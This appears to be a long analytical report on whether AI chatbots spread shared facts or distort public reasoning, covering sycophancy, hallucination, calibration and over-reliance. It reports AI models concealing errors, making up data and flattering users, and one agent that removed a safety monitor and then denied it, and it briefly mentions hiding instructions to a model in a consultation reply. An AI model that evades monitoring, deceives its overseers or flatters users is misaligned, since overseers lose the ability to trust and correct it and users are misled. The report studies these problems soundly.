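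Williams and Smith disagree about what a chatbot will say when the public and the experts hold different views. Many voters like rent control, for example, and most economists don't. Smith would expect a chatbot to land somewhere in between, while Williams would expect it to agree with the economists. The Argument describes training that favours Williams's prediction, since scholars and journalists wrote far more than their share of the text. From Arse to Elbow makes a related point about climate change. News organisations gave airtime to sceptics for the sake of balance, and although this coverage looked moderate, it moved the public away from expert opinion.

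In *Power to the laypeople!*, Lionel Page (2026) expects AI to reduce the authority of experts. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by pointing to his credentials. Large trials later found no benefit for hospitalised patients. Page's view is compatible with Williams's, although they seem at first to conflict, because a chatbot that summarises the evidence can both spread a field's consensus and help a layperson resist one confident expert in that field.

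### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in a *Financial Times* article of 28 March 2026, based on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). James Rosen-Birch, who criticised the article in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions drawn from the survey, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then estimated each simulated user's later opinion by averaging its original opinion with the chatbot's answer, weighting them 80% and 20% respectively.

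In passages that From Arse to Elbow quotes, Burn-Murdoch reports that every chatbot he looked at moved opinion away from the extremes. Grok guided users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Grok therefore pushed most people slightly to the right, but conservative hardliners towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch also found that the chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. These beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the whole population.

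If every user hears the same answer from the chatbot, the simulation's averaging formula brings them a fifth closer together, whatever that answer is. Suppose one user is at −8 and another at 8 on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). If the chatbot's answer is at 1, the first user ends at 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 1 = −6.2 and the second at 6.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 16 to 12.8. If the chatbot gives an extreme answer of 9, the users end at −4.6 and 8.2, and the gap is again 12.8. The simulation can therefore show where the chatbots' answers lie and whether they change to suit the user, but the weights in the average determine the size of the convergence.

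Burn-Murdoch took those weights from experimental evidence on persuasion, citing a December 2025 study in *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and that it doesn't support a general 20% shift towards whatever position a chatbot takes. Many people asking an ordinary question may not be open to persuasion. He also doubts that a language model playing a voter is a good guide to real voters, because models tend to be agreeable.

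The blog From Arse to Elbow questions the political scale in Burn-Murdoch's chart, which placed most Americans to the left of centre and many at the far-left end. After an exchange with him on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the extreme left was away from the Democratic Party's mainstream. Opinion also remained in two camps after the chatbots' nudges, with no large group in the middle.

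*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this with 4,088 Americans, who discussed 65 policy proposals with language models. Its standard of comparison is the deliberative poll, in which citizens discuss an issue with balanced information before giving their opinions. This design can measure how far people's views move, which Burn-Murdoch had to assume.

### Whether flattery would split users again

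The argument so far depends on different users getting much the same answer. A sycophantic chatbot would tell each side what it wanted to hear, and Rosen-Birch complains that Burn-Murdoch ignored this possibility.

Burn-Murdoch's formula gives a rough idea of how much flattery it would take to push users further apart. Suppose the chatbot meets each user halfway, so that the user at −8 hears −4 and the user at 8 hears 4. They end at −7.2 and 7.2, so the gap still shrinks, but only from 16 to 14.4. If the chatbot repeats each user's opinion exactly, the gap stays at 16. It grows only when the chatbot goes further than the user. Answers of −10 and 10, for example, would leave them 16.8 apart. Moderate sycophancy would therefore weaken the convergence without reversing it. But the formula leaves out confidence, and a user who keeps hearing their own opinion back may hold it more firmly and become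 less willing to listen to anyone else.

Vox describes a man who shared his paranoid delusions with ChatGPT for months, until it began to affirm them. Matthews says sycophancy gives him "the most pause". He suspects spirals like this one affect a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of large damages is pushing companies to prevent them, but he admits he doesn't know. Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation will bias chatbots' answers. He replies, in a passage that From Arse to Elbow quotes, that chatbots will still be much more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use.

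A UK experiment gives Williams some support. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine. In follow-up trials, telling the chatbots to use sycophantic or persuasive techniques made no difference to the beliefs participants formed. This is reassuring about people who research a factual question, but less informative about someone who has confided in the same assistant for a year. The experiment also suggests that chatbots are not much better than search engines, although Williams mainly compares them with social media.

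Chatbots may become more personalised, which would undermine Matthews's point that they treat everyone alike until they know something about the user. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations already has that knowledge when a new question comes in. Vox also worries that a company that fails to win business customers might compete for attention instead, and flattery is good at holding it.

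Users can also create divergence by asking chatbots for the best case for whatever they already believe. The Argument replies that this doesn't make chatbots a decentralised medium, because a few companies still produce all the answers, much as gatekeeping institutions controlled early printing. This is a weak defence of the claim about shared facts, because readers still ended up on opposite sides of the Reformation despite those gatekeepers.

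### Whether the consensus would be right

Even if chatbots draw people toward shared views, those views may be wrong, as they often were with network television. In 1961 CBS fired correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. According to Vox, the same media system helped the US government wage a war "in the name of lies". From Arse to Elbow predicts that some of today's fringe opinions will prove correct, and warns that chatbots will push them further to the margins.

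Matthews replies that the television consensus could change. A few years later, Howard Smith could have said the same things without trouble. But it changed partly because campaigners outside the consensus kept pressing their case, and a medium that discourages fringe views in general will discourage good ones too. An honest and calibrated chatbot could reduce this problem by setting out the minority's evidence and giving the odds that the minority is right. Vox also warns that experts' honest mistakes could become harder to notice once every chatbot repeats them.

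The best argument for Smith's pull towards the middle is that moving people to their average opinion reduces their average error, whatever the facts are. Suppose half of a town is 90% sure that a rumour is true and the other half is only 10% sure. Whichever half is right, the average Brier score (the squared-error penalty, for which lower is better) is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41. If a chatbot moves everyone to 50%, the average falls to 0.25, even if the chatbot has no information about the rumour.

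Now suppose the chatbot takes a side and everyone becomes 90% confident in its answer. The penalty is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. On disputed rumours like this one, the chatbot must be right more than half the time to leave the town better informed than before, and more than 70% of the time to do better than saying 50%. Those thresholds aren't hard to meet on questions with plenty of published evidence, but they may be impossible to meet on breaking news, when the only source could be one mistaken article.

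One study Smith cites for AI's persuasive power found, as he himself notes, that chatbots persuade people with large amounts of information, much of it wrong.

Questions of political values may have no correct answer for people to converge on. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, asked three chatbots, one of them Chinese, the same 15 questions and found that they tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them. Researchers in Denmark found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots favour certain parties when users ask how to vote, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). A chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted voting advice pushes their views together without giving them shared facts.

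The quality of the consensus also depends on the sources chatbots draw on. Vox points out that chatbots divert revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise, and that marketers fill online forums with product plugs in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. If this continues, chatbots' answers could get worse even while they still agree with each other.

Finally, chatbots mostly inform people who ask. Others get their politics from whatever they happen to see, and AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce. Kotran (2026) reports in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements during the 2026 US midterms. Kotran had earlier warned that deepfakes could cause a series of crises, but also cites a report from Harvard's Ash Center that had found no standout case of deepfakes significantly misleading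 voters by late October. Smaller or slower effects would be much harder to detect.

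## The case against: dependence, concentrated authority and small effects

Forethought and Matthews disagree about whether good AI needs special effort, but both assume that more accurate answers will help a society reason better. Some critics think accurate answers will give people less reason to think for themselves. Others worry about the authority of a source that people can't check or argue with, even if it tells the truth. Many political scientists expect AI to change political beliefs very little, for better or worse.

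### Why better answers could weaken reasoning

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes a "performance-reasoning trade-off". As a model gets better at a task, people have less incentive to reason through it themselves. Hila argues that people have to rely on others because nobody can master every subject, and that this works only if somebody in each field does the reasoning.

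People can also be right without understanding why. One builder might use Pythagoras's theorem because reliable textbooks teach it, and another because she has followed the proof. Both will cut a rafter to the right length, but only the second can explain why the method fails when the corner isn't square. Hila calls this kind of understanding "reflective knowledge", and thinks societies can correct and extend what they know because some people have it. In Hila's view, language models don't have it, though they reliably pass on what people have already worked out.

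The remaining premise is that people tend to take the easiest route to an acceptable answer, and reason things through mainly when a school, an employer or a profession rewards them for it. A more reliable assistant makes the easy route more attractive.

If all this is right, each user saves time and usually gets a correct answer. But as more people stop reasoning, fewer of them can recognise a wrong answer in their own field, so mistakes get into medical or legal decisions unnoticed. Newcomers then learn the lower standard as normal. Future models may also get worse, because they learn from text written by people who understand less.

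A hypothetical example shows how individuals could gain while the group loses. An assistant answers 10,000 questions and gets 1,000 wrong. Twenty people ask each question, each has a 20% chance of checking the original source, and anyone who finds an error tells the others. The chance that nobody checks a given answer is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so about 12 errors go unnoticed. A better assistant then gets only 200 answers wrong, and people respond by checking only 5% of the time. The chance that nobody checks rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 72 errors go unnoticed, six times as many as before.

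If people still checked 15% of the time, only about 8 errors would remain, and the better assistant would help both the individual and the group. The argument therefore depends on how far checking falls and on whether the person who finds an error can reach everyone else, which professional fact-checkers rarely manage.

Some evidence suggests that AI help reduces effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had used AI on arithmetic and reading tasks did worse and gave up more often after losing access to it than people who had never had it.

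The weakest premise is that models only pass on human knowledge. An AI system that finds and proves new results doesn't depend on human understanding in this way, so its answers needn't get worse as people reason less, although people would still lose the ability to check them. Hila also concedes that the decline might correct itself. If the stock of reliable knowledge stopped growing, people would again have a reason to think for themselves. And someone who uses a chatbot to learn a subject, rather than just to finish an assignment, may understand it better. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* compares deliberation to a muscle that weakens without use and strengthens with training.

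Optimists can also ask what people would do without a chatbot. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot can look harmful or helpful depending on what it replaces, just as a new drug can beat a placebo but lose to the existing treatment. Someone who asks Grok about a post on polling stations would probably not have read council notices instead, so the assistant replaces very little reasoning. The worry is more serious for people whose job is to reason for others, such as doctors, journalists and scientists.

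### Illusions of understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, raise a similar worry about scientists. They identify four roles for AI in research, which *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) summarises. An "Oracle" digests the literature, a "Surrogate" generates data in place of human participants, a "Quant" analyses data, and an "Arbiter" helps with peer review.

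Using AI in these roles could make scientists think they understand more than they do. *AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* reproduces Messeri and Crockett's diagram of how this might happen. A researcher whose AI model predicts a disease well may overestimate how well she understands the disease. Scientists in a field that tests only the hypotheses its AI tools can handle may believe they are exploring every testable one. Researchers may also assume that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it covers all of them, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

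People overestimated their own understanding long before AI. Someone asked how a toilet works, for example, may be surprised to find they can't explain it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this may be partly because people count what they could easily look up as something they know. If so, they should overestimate their understanding more as looking things up gets easier.

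Messeri and Crockett's larger concern is the effect on a whole field. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns of a phase in which "we produce more but understand less". For example, if simulated participants are cheap and instant, psychologists may neglect questions that take months of fieldwork. A few methods and viewpoints would then dominate, making the field less innovative and leaving fewer people able to notice its mistakes.

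Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists have ways to expose false confidence. They can publish their predictions before collecting data, or state a theory as a formal model precise enough to be proved wrong. These methods work even when researchers feel sure they understand, so they are a good defence against overconfidence in a particular theory. They help less with neglected questions, because they only test ideas that researchers have thought to study. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* adds that scientists avoid some illusions by thinking carefully and critically, which is work they may be handing over to LLMs.

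### A truthful source that people can't argue with

Even if an assistant were right about almost everything, there would be reasons to worry about people simply believing it. Philosophers use the term "epistemic agency" for a person's control over their beliefs and how they form and revise them. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this matters for democracy because voting and public debate presuppose that citizens have some control over their political beliefs. If someone else manipulates those beliefs, a vote no longer expresses the voter's judgement.

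People can rely on others without giving up this control. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Marchal and colleagues cite, held that well-placed trust depends on believing that a source speaks truthfully and recognises the limits of its expertise. An honest, calibrated assistant might meet both conditions. But users also need a way to check whether it does, which is difficult when the company keeps the training data and the model's parameters secret.

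Democracies also have to settle disputes between people who may never agree, and a correct answer isn't enough to do that. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. A majority vote provides one because everyone can see how the votes produced the outcome. Lazar and Manuali think procedures for settling these disputes must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models don't meet these requirements and perhaps never will.

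Some projects use models to summarise citizens' comments, draft statements meant to win wide support, predict how individuals would vote, or guide discussions. For example, a council might ask residents which polling stations to close and have a model write a compromise from 2,000 replies. Residents who dislike the compromise can't inspect how the model reached it, and a second run might produce a different one. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in their reply.

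The summary might also leave out something important, because models tend to capture points that many people make and miss unusual ones, such as a reply from the one wheelchair user who can't reach the remaining station. Council staff make mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali expect the biases of different people to partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same bias in every consultation. Citizens also sometimes change their minds after meeting people who disagree with them, and they lose that opportunity if a model trained on their existing opinions votes for them.

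Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions but use them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, argue and organise. Models could reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, translate for people who struggle with the national language, or help them get advice that is hard to find on government websites. In 2024 Lazar and Manuali thought models were not yet trustworthy enough to do this, but that developers could train and test them for it.

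This division is sensible because people can ignore a bad summary more easily than a binding decision. It protects them less if nearly everyone consults the same assistant before voting. The count would still be transparent, but one company could influence what most voters believe.

### AI as a social technology

Some social scientists describe AI as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relations between people, like a market or a bureaucracy. They think it is a mistake to treat AI mainly as a set of individual agents that may or may not be honest. Large societies depend on simplified summaries. A manufacturer can learn from a rising price that tin is scarce without knowing what happened at the mine, and a census reduces millions of lives to a few tables. A language model is similarly a summary of an enormous amount of text. Its users are dealing indirectly with the people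 who wrote that text, though it feels like talking to a machine.

Every summary leaves something out, and whoever makes it gains some power over the people it describes. Developers train models to do well on average, which usually makes them perform worse in rare situations. Models are therefore more likely to give poor answers to small groups and in new circumstances, and there may be no sign that anything is wrong.

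AI can also change who hears about errors. A reader who doubts the report of ten closed polling stations might write to the local news site, and the editor might correct the article. If the reader asks an assistant instead, the editor may never learn of the mistake, and the article could stay uncorrected even if the assistant's answer is perfect.

Public arguments can also build agreement that a good answer alone wouldn't. In the United States, doctors, patients and donor families took a decade to settle on an algorithm for allocating donor kidneys, which most of them could accept even if they weren't all happy with it. An AI system might have proposed the same algorithm in a minute without giving those who disliked it any reason to accept it. However, a decade is a long delay for patients who need kidneys.

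Optimists can reply that people already depend on doctors, encyclopedias and newspapers. Assistants might even weaken some existing authorities. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an assistant could explain a lawyer's jargon, look for a financial broker's conflicts of interest, and offer questions to ask. They also want assistants to show the evidence behind a conclusion and explain what would overturn it, which most people don't get from their doctor.

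This answers anyone who objects to deference in general, but relying on a doctor is safer than relying on an AI, partly because of the institutions around medicine. Doctors need licences, and patients can get a second opinion or sue. Newspapers print corrections and have rivals eager to expose their mistakes. Similar institutions for AI are at an early stage. Matthews argues that AI assistants all learned from similar text. If so, a second opinion from another assistant may not help much, because groups outperform individuals only when their members' mistakes are at least partly independent.

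### Why the effects might be small

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that even with widespread AI use, most people will still consume little political news and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. AI would then mostly reinforce what people already read and do.

Research on political campaigns supports this view. *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), notes that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet studies of political advertising generally find small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found that these had, on average, no effect on how people voted in general elections. Their nine new experiments also showed an average effect of zero. In another study, an eight-month campaign showed about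 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each and barely changed turnout.

People have usually formed party loyalties and group identities long before a campaign reaches them. They also tend to give their own beliefs more weight than what others tell them. Both tendencies make propaganda less effective, but they also limit what truthful AI could achieve. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about candidates or intend to vote.

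Tappin notes that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes than to watch a short advertisement. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that shifted opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale would move the average voter by only 0.2 points if 2% of voters agreed to talk to it. An advertisement that shifted opinions by one point and reached half of all voters would move the average by 0.5 points. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the long, information-dense exchanges in which AI persuades best may be difficult to achieve in real life.

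*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, however, predicts larger effects where AI lets groups with few resources produce content or monitor people. It also warns that governments that control AI development could build their preferred account of events into the technology.

Optimists can answer that campaign advertising is a poor comparison. People see advertisements without asking for them and know they are partisan, but they choose to consult an assistant and may do so for years. Simon and Altay point out that people readily accept facts from sources they trust, especially when those sources agree, as with the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died. Matthews's claim is about shared facts, so it could be true even if no one changes their vote. Many questions people ask assistants, such as which treatment to choose, have nothing to do with party loyalty.

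Evidence is most limited on long-term use, since even an eight-month advertising campaign is short compared with years of asking the same assistant. If people rarely change their minds, as the small-effects view holds, a company that controls a popular assistant has less power over their political beliefs than other critics of AI fear. The company could still weaken their habit of checking claims without changing their politics.

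### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Optimists and critics disagree about:

1. whether assistants are honest and calibrated, and whether companies profit from keeping them so
2. whether conversations with AI move people towards the truth, and how long any change lasts
3. whether AI fact-checking works in public use
4. whether debate and mediation tools improve people's judgement
5. whether people notice an assistant's mistakes, and keep checking as it improves
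6. how many mistakes people share when a few companies supply most answers, and whether outsiders can correct them

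## Whether assistants are honest and calibrated, and whether it pays to keep them so

Matthews and Williams expect ordinary chatbots to spread accurate information, and Forethought wants to build better tools out of the same language models. Both hopes depend on models being usually right and giving some warning when they might be wrong. Models have become much more accurate, but the evidence that they give good warnings is weaker.

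### Made-up answers

A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, against 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same web page gave 2% and 9.4% three hours later, and that the original figures were back by the next evening. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run. Either pair of figures shows a large improvement, but a variation of two points is about half of Astra's 4.2% rate.

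Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, doesn't give the number of test items. If the test had 100 questions, a measured rate of 4% would be consistent with a true rate between about 1.5% and 10%. With 2,000 questions, the range would be roughly 3% to 5%. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about a page long and includes results on cases that users had flagged, which are probably harder than ordinary questions.

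New releases don't always improve on old ones. GPT-6.2 did well on benchmarks when it came out in November, but developers who tried it complained of more hallucinations, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

An honest model can still hallucinate, because it may believe what it says. Hiding a mistake is dishonest, and current models do that too. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models concealing errors or making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). A month later it reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). These individual cases show that such deception happens, but not how often. The Astra system card also describes tests for deception,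 including one with a broken search tool, where a dishonest model might invent results instead of telling the user that the search had failed.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model of the time for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper shows that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the collection were true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that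 the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed.

The general proof compares writing with judging. Take a list that is half true statements and half random errors, and let the model sort it by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that wrote only true statements would be good at this, so one that sorts badly must also write errors. Roughly,

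error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting,

as long as possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model that missorts 10% of the list would therefore write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

A calibrated model can still make confident errors. A model with no information about somebody's birthday might correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But to answer, it has to pick one date, and the reader sees "15 June" with no sign that the other 364 dates were about as likely.

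Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer with made-up details.

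OpenAI's own summary of the paper compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4.

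Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, so it should answer. One that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. A tester can repeat the test at different thresholds to find out whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, without asking it to state a probability.

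They want this rule in the main benchmarks that companies already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if every other test still rewarded guessing.

Some independent testers have moved in this direction. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions on which a wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining doesn't affect the score. Only three of the models in the original paper scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time, answered 53% of the questions correctly, more than any rival. But on the rest, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Those models are now a year old, but they show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still be bad at declining the ones it can't.

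Like benchmarks, people's ratings of answers can reward a model more for inventing something plausible than for admitting that it isn't sure. Developers train models on these ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates, with a database of answers, a calculator, and the response "I don't know" to everything else. The two results seem compatible, since Xu's proof is about giving the right answer to every question and Kalai's system would decline most of them. Such a system would be honest but nearly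 useless, so the practical problem is getting models to decline at the right times.

There is some reason to think assistants could be well calibrated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes research finding that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In a 2023 chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. The pretrained model evidently contained information about uncertainty, and later training made its answers reflect that information less accurately, which is easier to fix than if the information had never existed.

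### Forecasting

Questions about the future are a harder test of calibration because no model can have memorised the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that asks models and people for the probability of future events and later scores their forecasts with a version of the Brier score. On the ordinary Brier score, lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25.

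In the institute's October 2025 comparison, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed.

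Either way, this is encouraging for the optimists. A model that is confidently wrong much of the time can't score near 0.1. The result also suggests that models can express uncertainty well when a task requires a number and penalizes overconfidence, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But a user who asks a chatbot whether a ceasefire will hold may get several fluent paragraphs and no number. Tests like this are also limited to questions that resolve fairly soon, which leaves out many that matter most to a government or a voter, such as what a pension reform will do over thirty years.

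### Questions without an answer key

A common objection is that AI improves fastest where a computer can easily check its work, and lags on strategy, philosophy and the softer sciences. A comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this is because models need far more examples than people do to learn something, and make up for it by training on enormous amounts of data. That works for games, mathematics and programming, where feedback is plentiful, but nobody can supply millions of marked answers on long-term strategy.

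Mathematics shows how far a model can get with good feedback. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026, according to Forlini, OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a much more difficult set of problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People who could never follow such a proof can still be confident that it is right, so for that kind of question it hardly matters whether the assistant is honest.

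Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested the other extreme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers in the field scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident in the comparison and the scores differed by at least two points. A model then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair.

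The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would do so 77% of the time, and random guessing would get 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Some models that are excellent at long practical tasks scored close to chance.

The test has several weaknesses. Its answer key consists of researchers' opinions about which proposals are better, and these could be wrong. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering, so on typical pairs there may be little expert judgement for a model to match. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objects that the model did very little thinking and couldn't search the web.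 Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals written for different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown two proposals for the same prompt focus too much on how well each one answers the prompt.

Even so, the contrast with mathematics is large, and many public disputes look more like TASTE than like Lean. Whether a city should cap rents depends partly on which of several imperfect studies to believe. An assistant with poor judgement could still be useful if it told users that it was close to guessing. In TASTE, each model gives a probability that one proposal will win, but the headline figure counts only whether that probability is above or below 50%. A model with 51% confidence in every choice would get the same score as one that made the same choices with 99% confidence, although the second would be much more misleading.

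### Flattery

Pleasing the user is an easy way to earn a good rating on a question that nobody can check. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot "overly flattering or agreeable", as The Verge reported. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which came partly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

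A small preference for flattery can do a lot of damage in training. If 60% of users would give a thumbs-up to a frank answer and 65% to a flattering one, nobody would notice the difference in their own conversations, but training on millions of ratings would push the model steadily towards flattery.

Roth's *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that a few expert testers said the model seemed "slightly off" before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead. In its published guidelines earlier that year, the company had also ruled out flattery, writing that models should act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*.

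Controlled experiments suggest that flattery affects people's judgement and that people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

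Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the disagreeing one was very biased.

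The UK experiment that compared chatbots with search engines found no effect of sycophancy on what people came to believe. This may be because its participants were researching factual questions about political issues, whereas Rathje and colleagues, who did find an effect on attitudes, had people discuss opinions they already held. They traced that effect mainly to a one-sided choice of facts, and a chatbot has less of a side to take when someone brings a question instead of an opinion. If this explanation is right, flattery is most harmful when people use an assistant to think through something they already feel strongly about.

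Models have improved since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic answers in under 6% of cases on a test designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users were unhappy about losing GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which suggests that strong attachment to it was mostly limited to a small minority.

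### What companies earn from accuracy

Companies have financial reasons to make their models accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* advertises better factuality alongside better coding, presumably because customers ask for it. Professional customers can also check what they buy. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, and a judge may catch an invented precedent in a law firm's filing. According to 极客公园, one well-known entrepreneur called GPT-6.2 basically unusable eight minutes after its release.

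Legal risk also gives companies a reason to keep assistants accurate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had given wrong answers about bereavement fares. But the airline, rather than the chatbot's developer, had to pay, and only because one customer had lost a definite sum of money. If a chatbot leaves a million people slightly too sure of their political opinions, none of them has much basis for a lawsuit.

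Ordinary users are less able than professional ones to tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they often ask about things they don't know. The experiments on sycophancy further weaken the optimists' case, because people thought the flattering model was more trustworthy. A company whose users say they want an accurate and unbiased assistant could therefore satisfy them by making it more agreeable.

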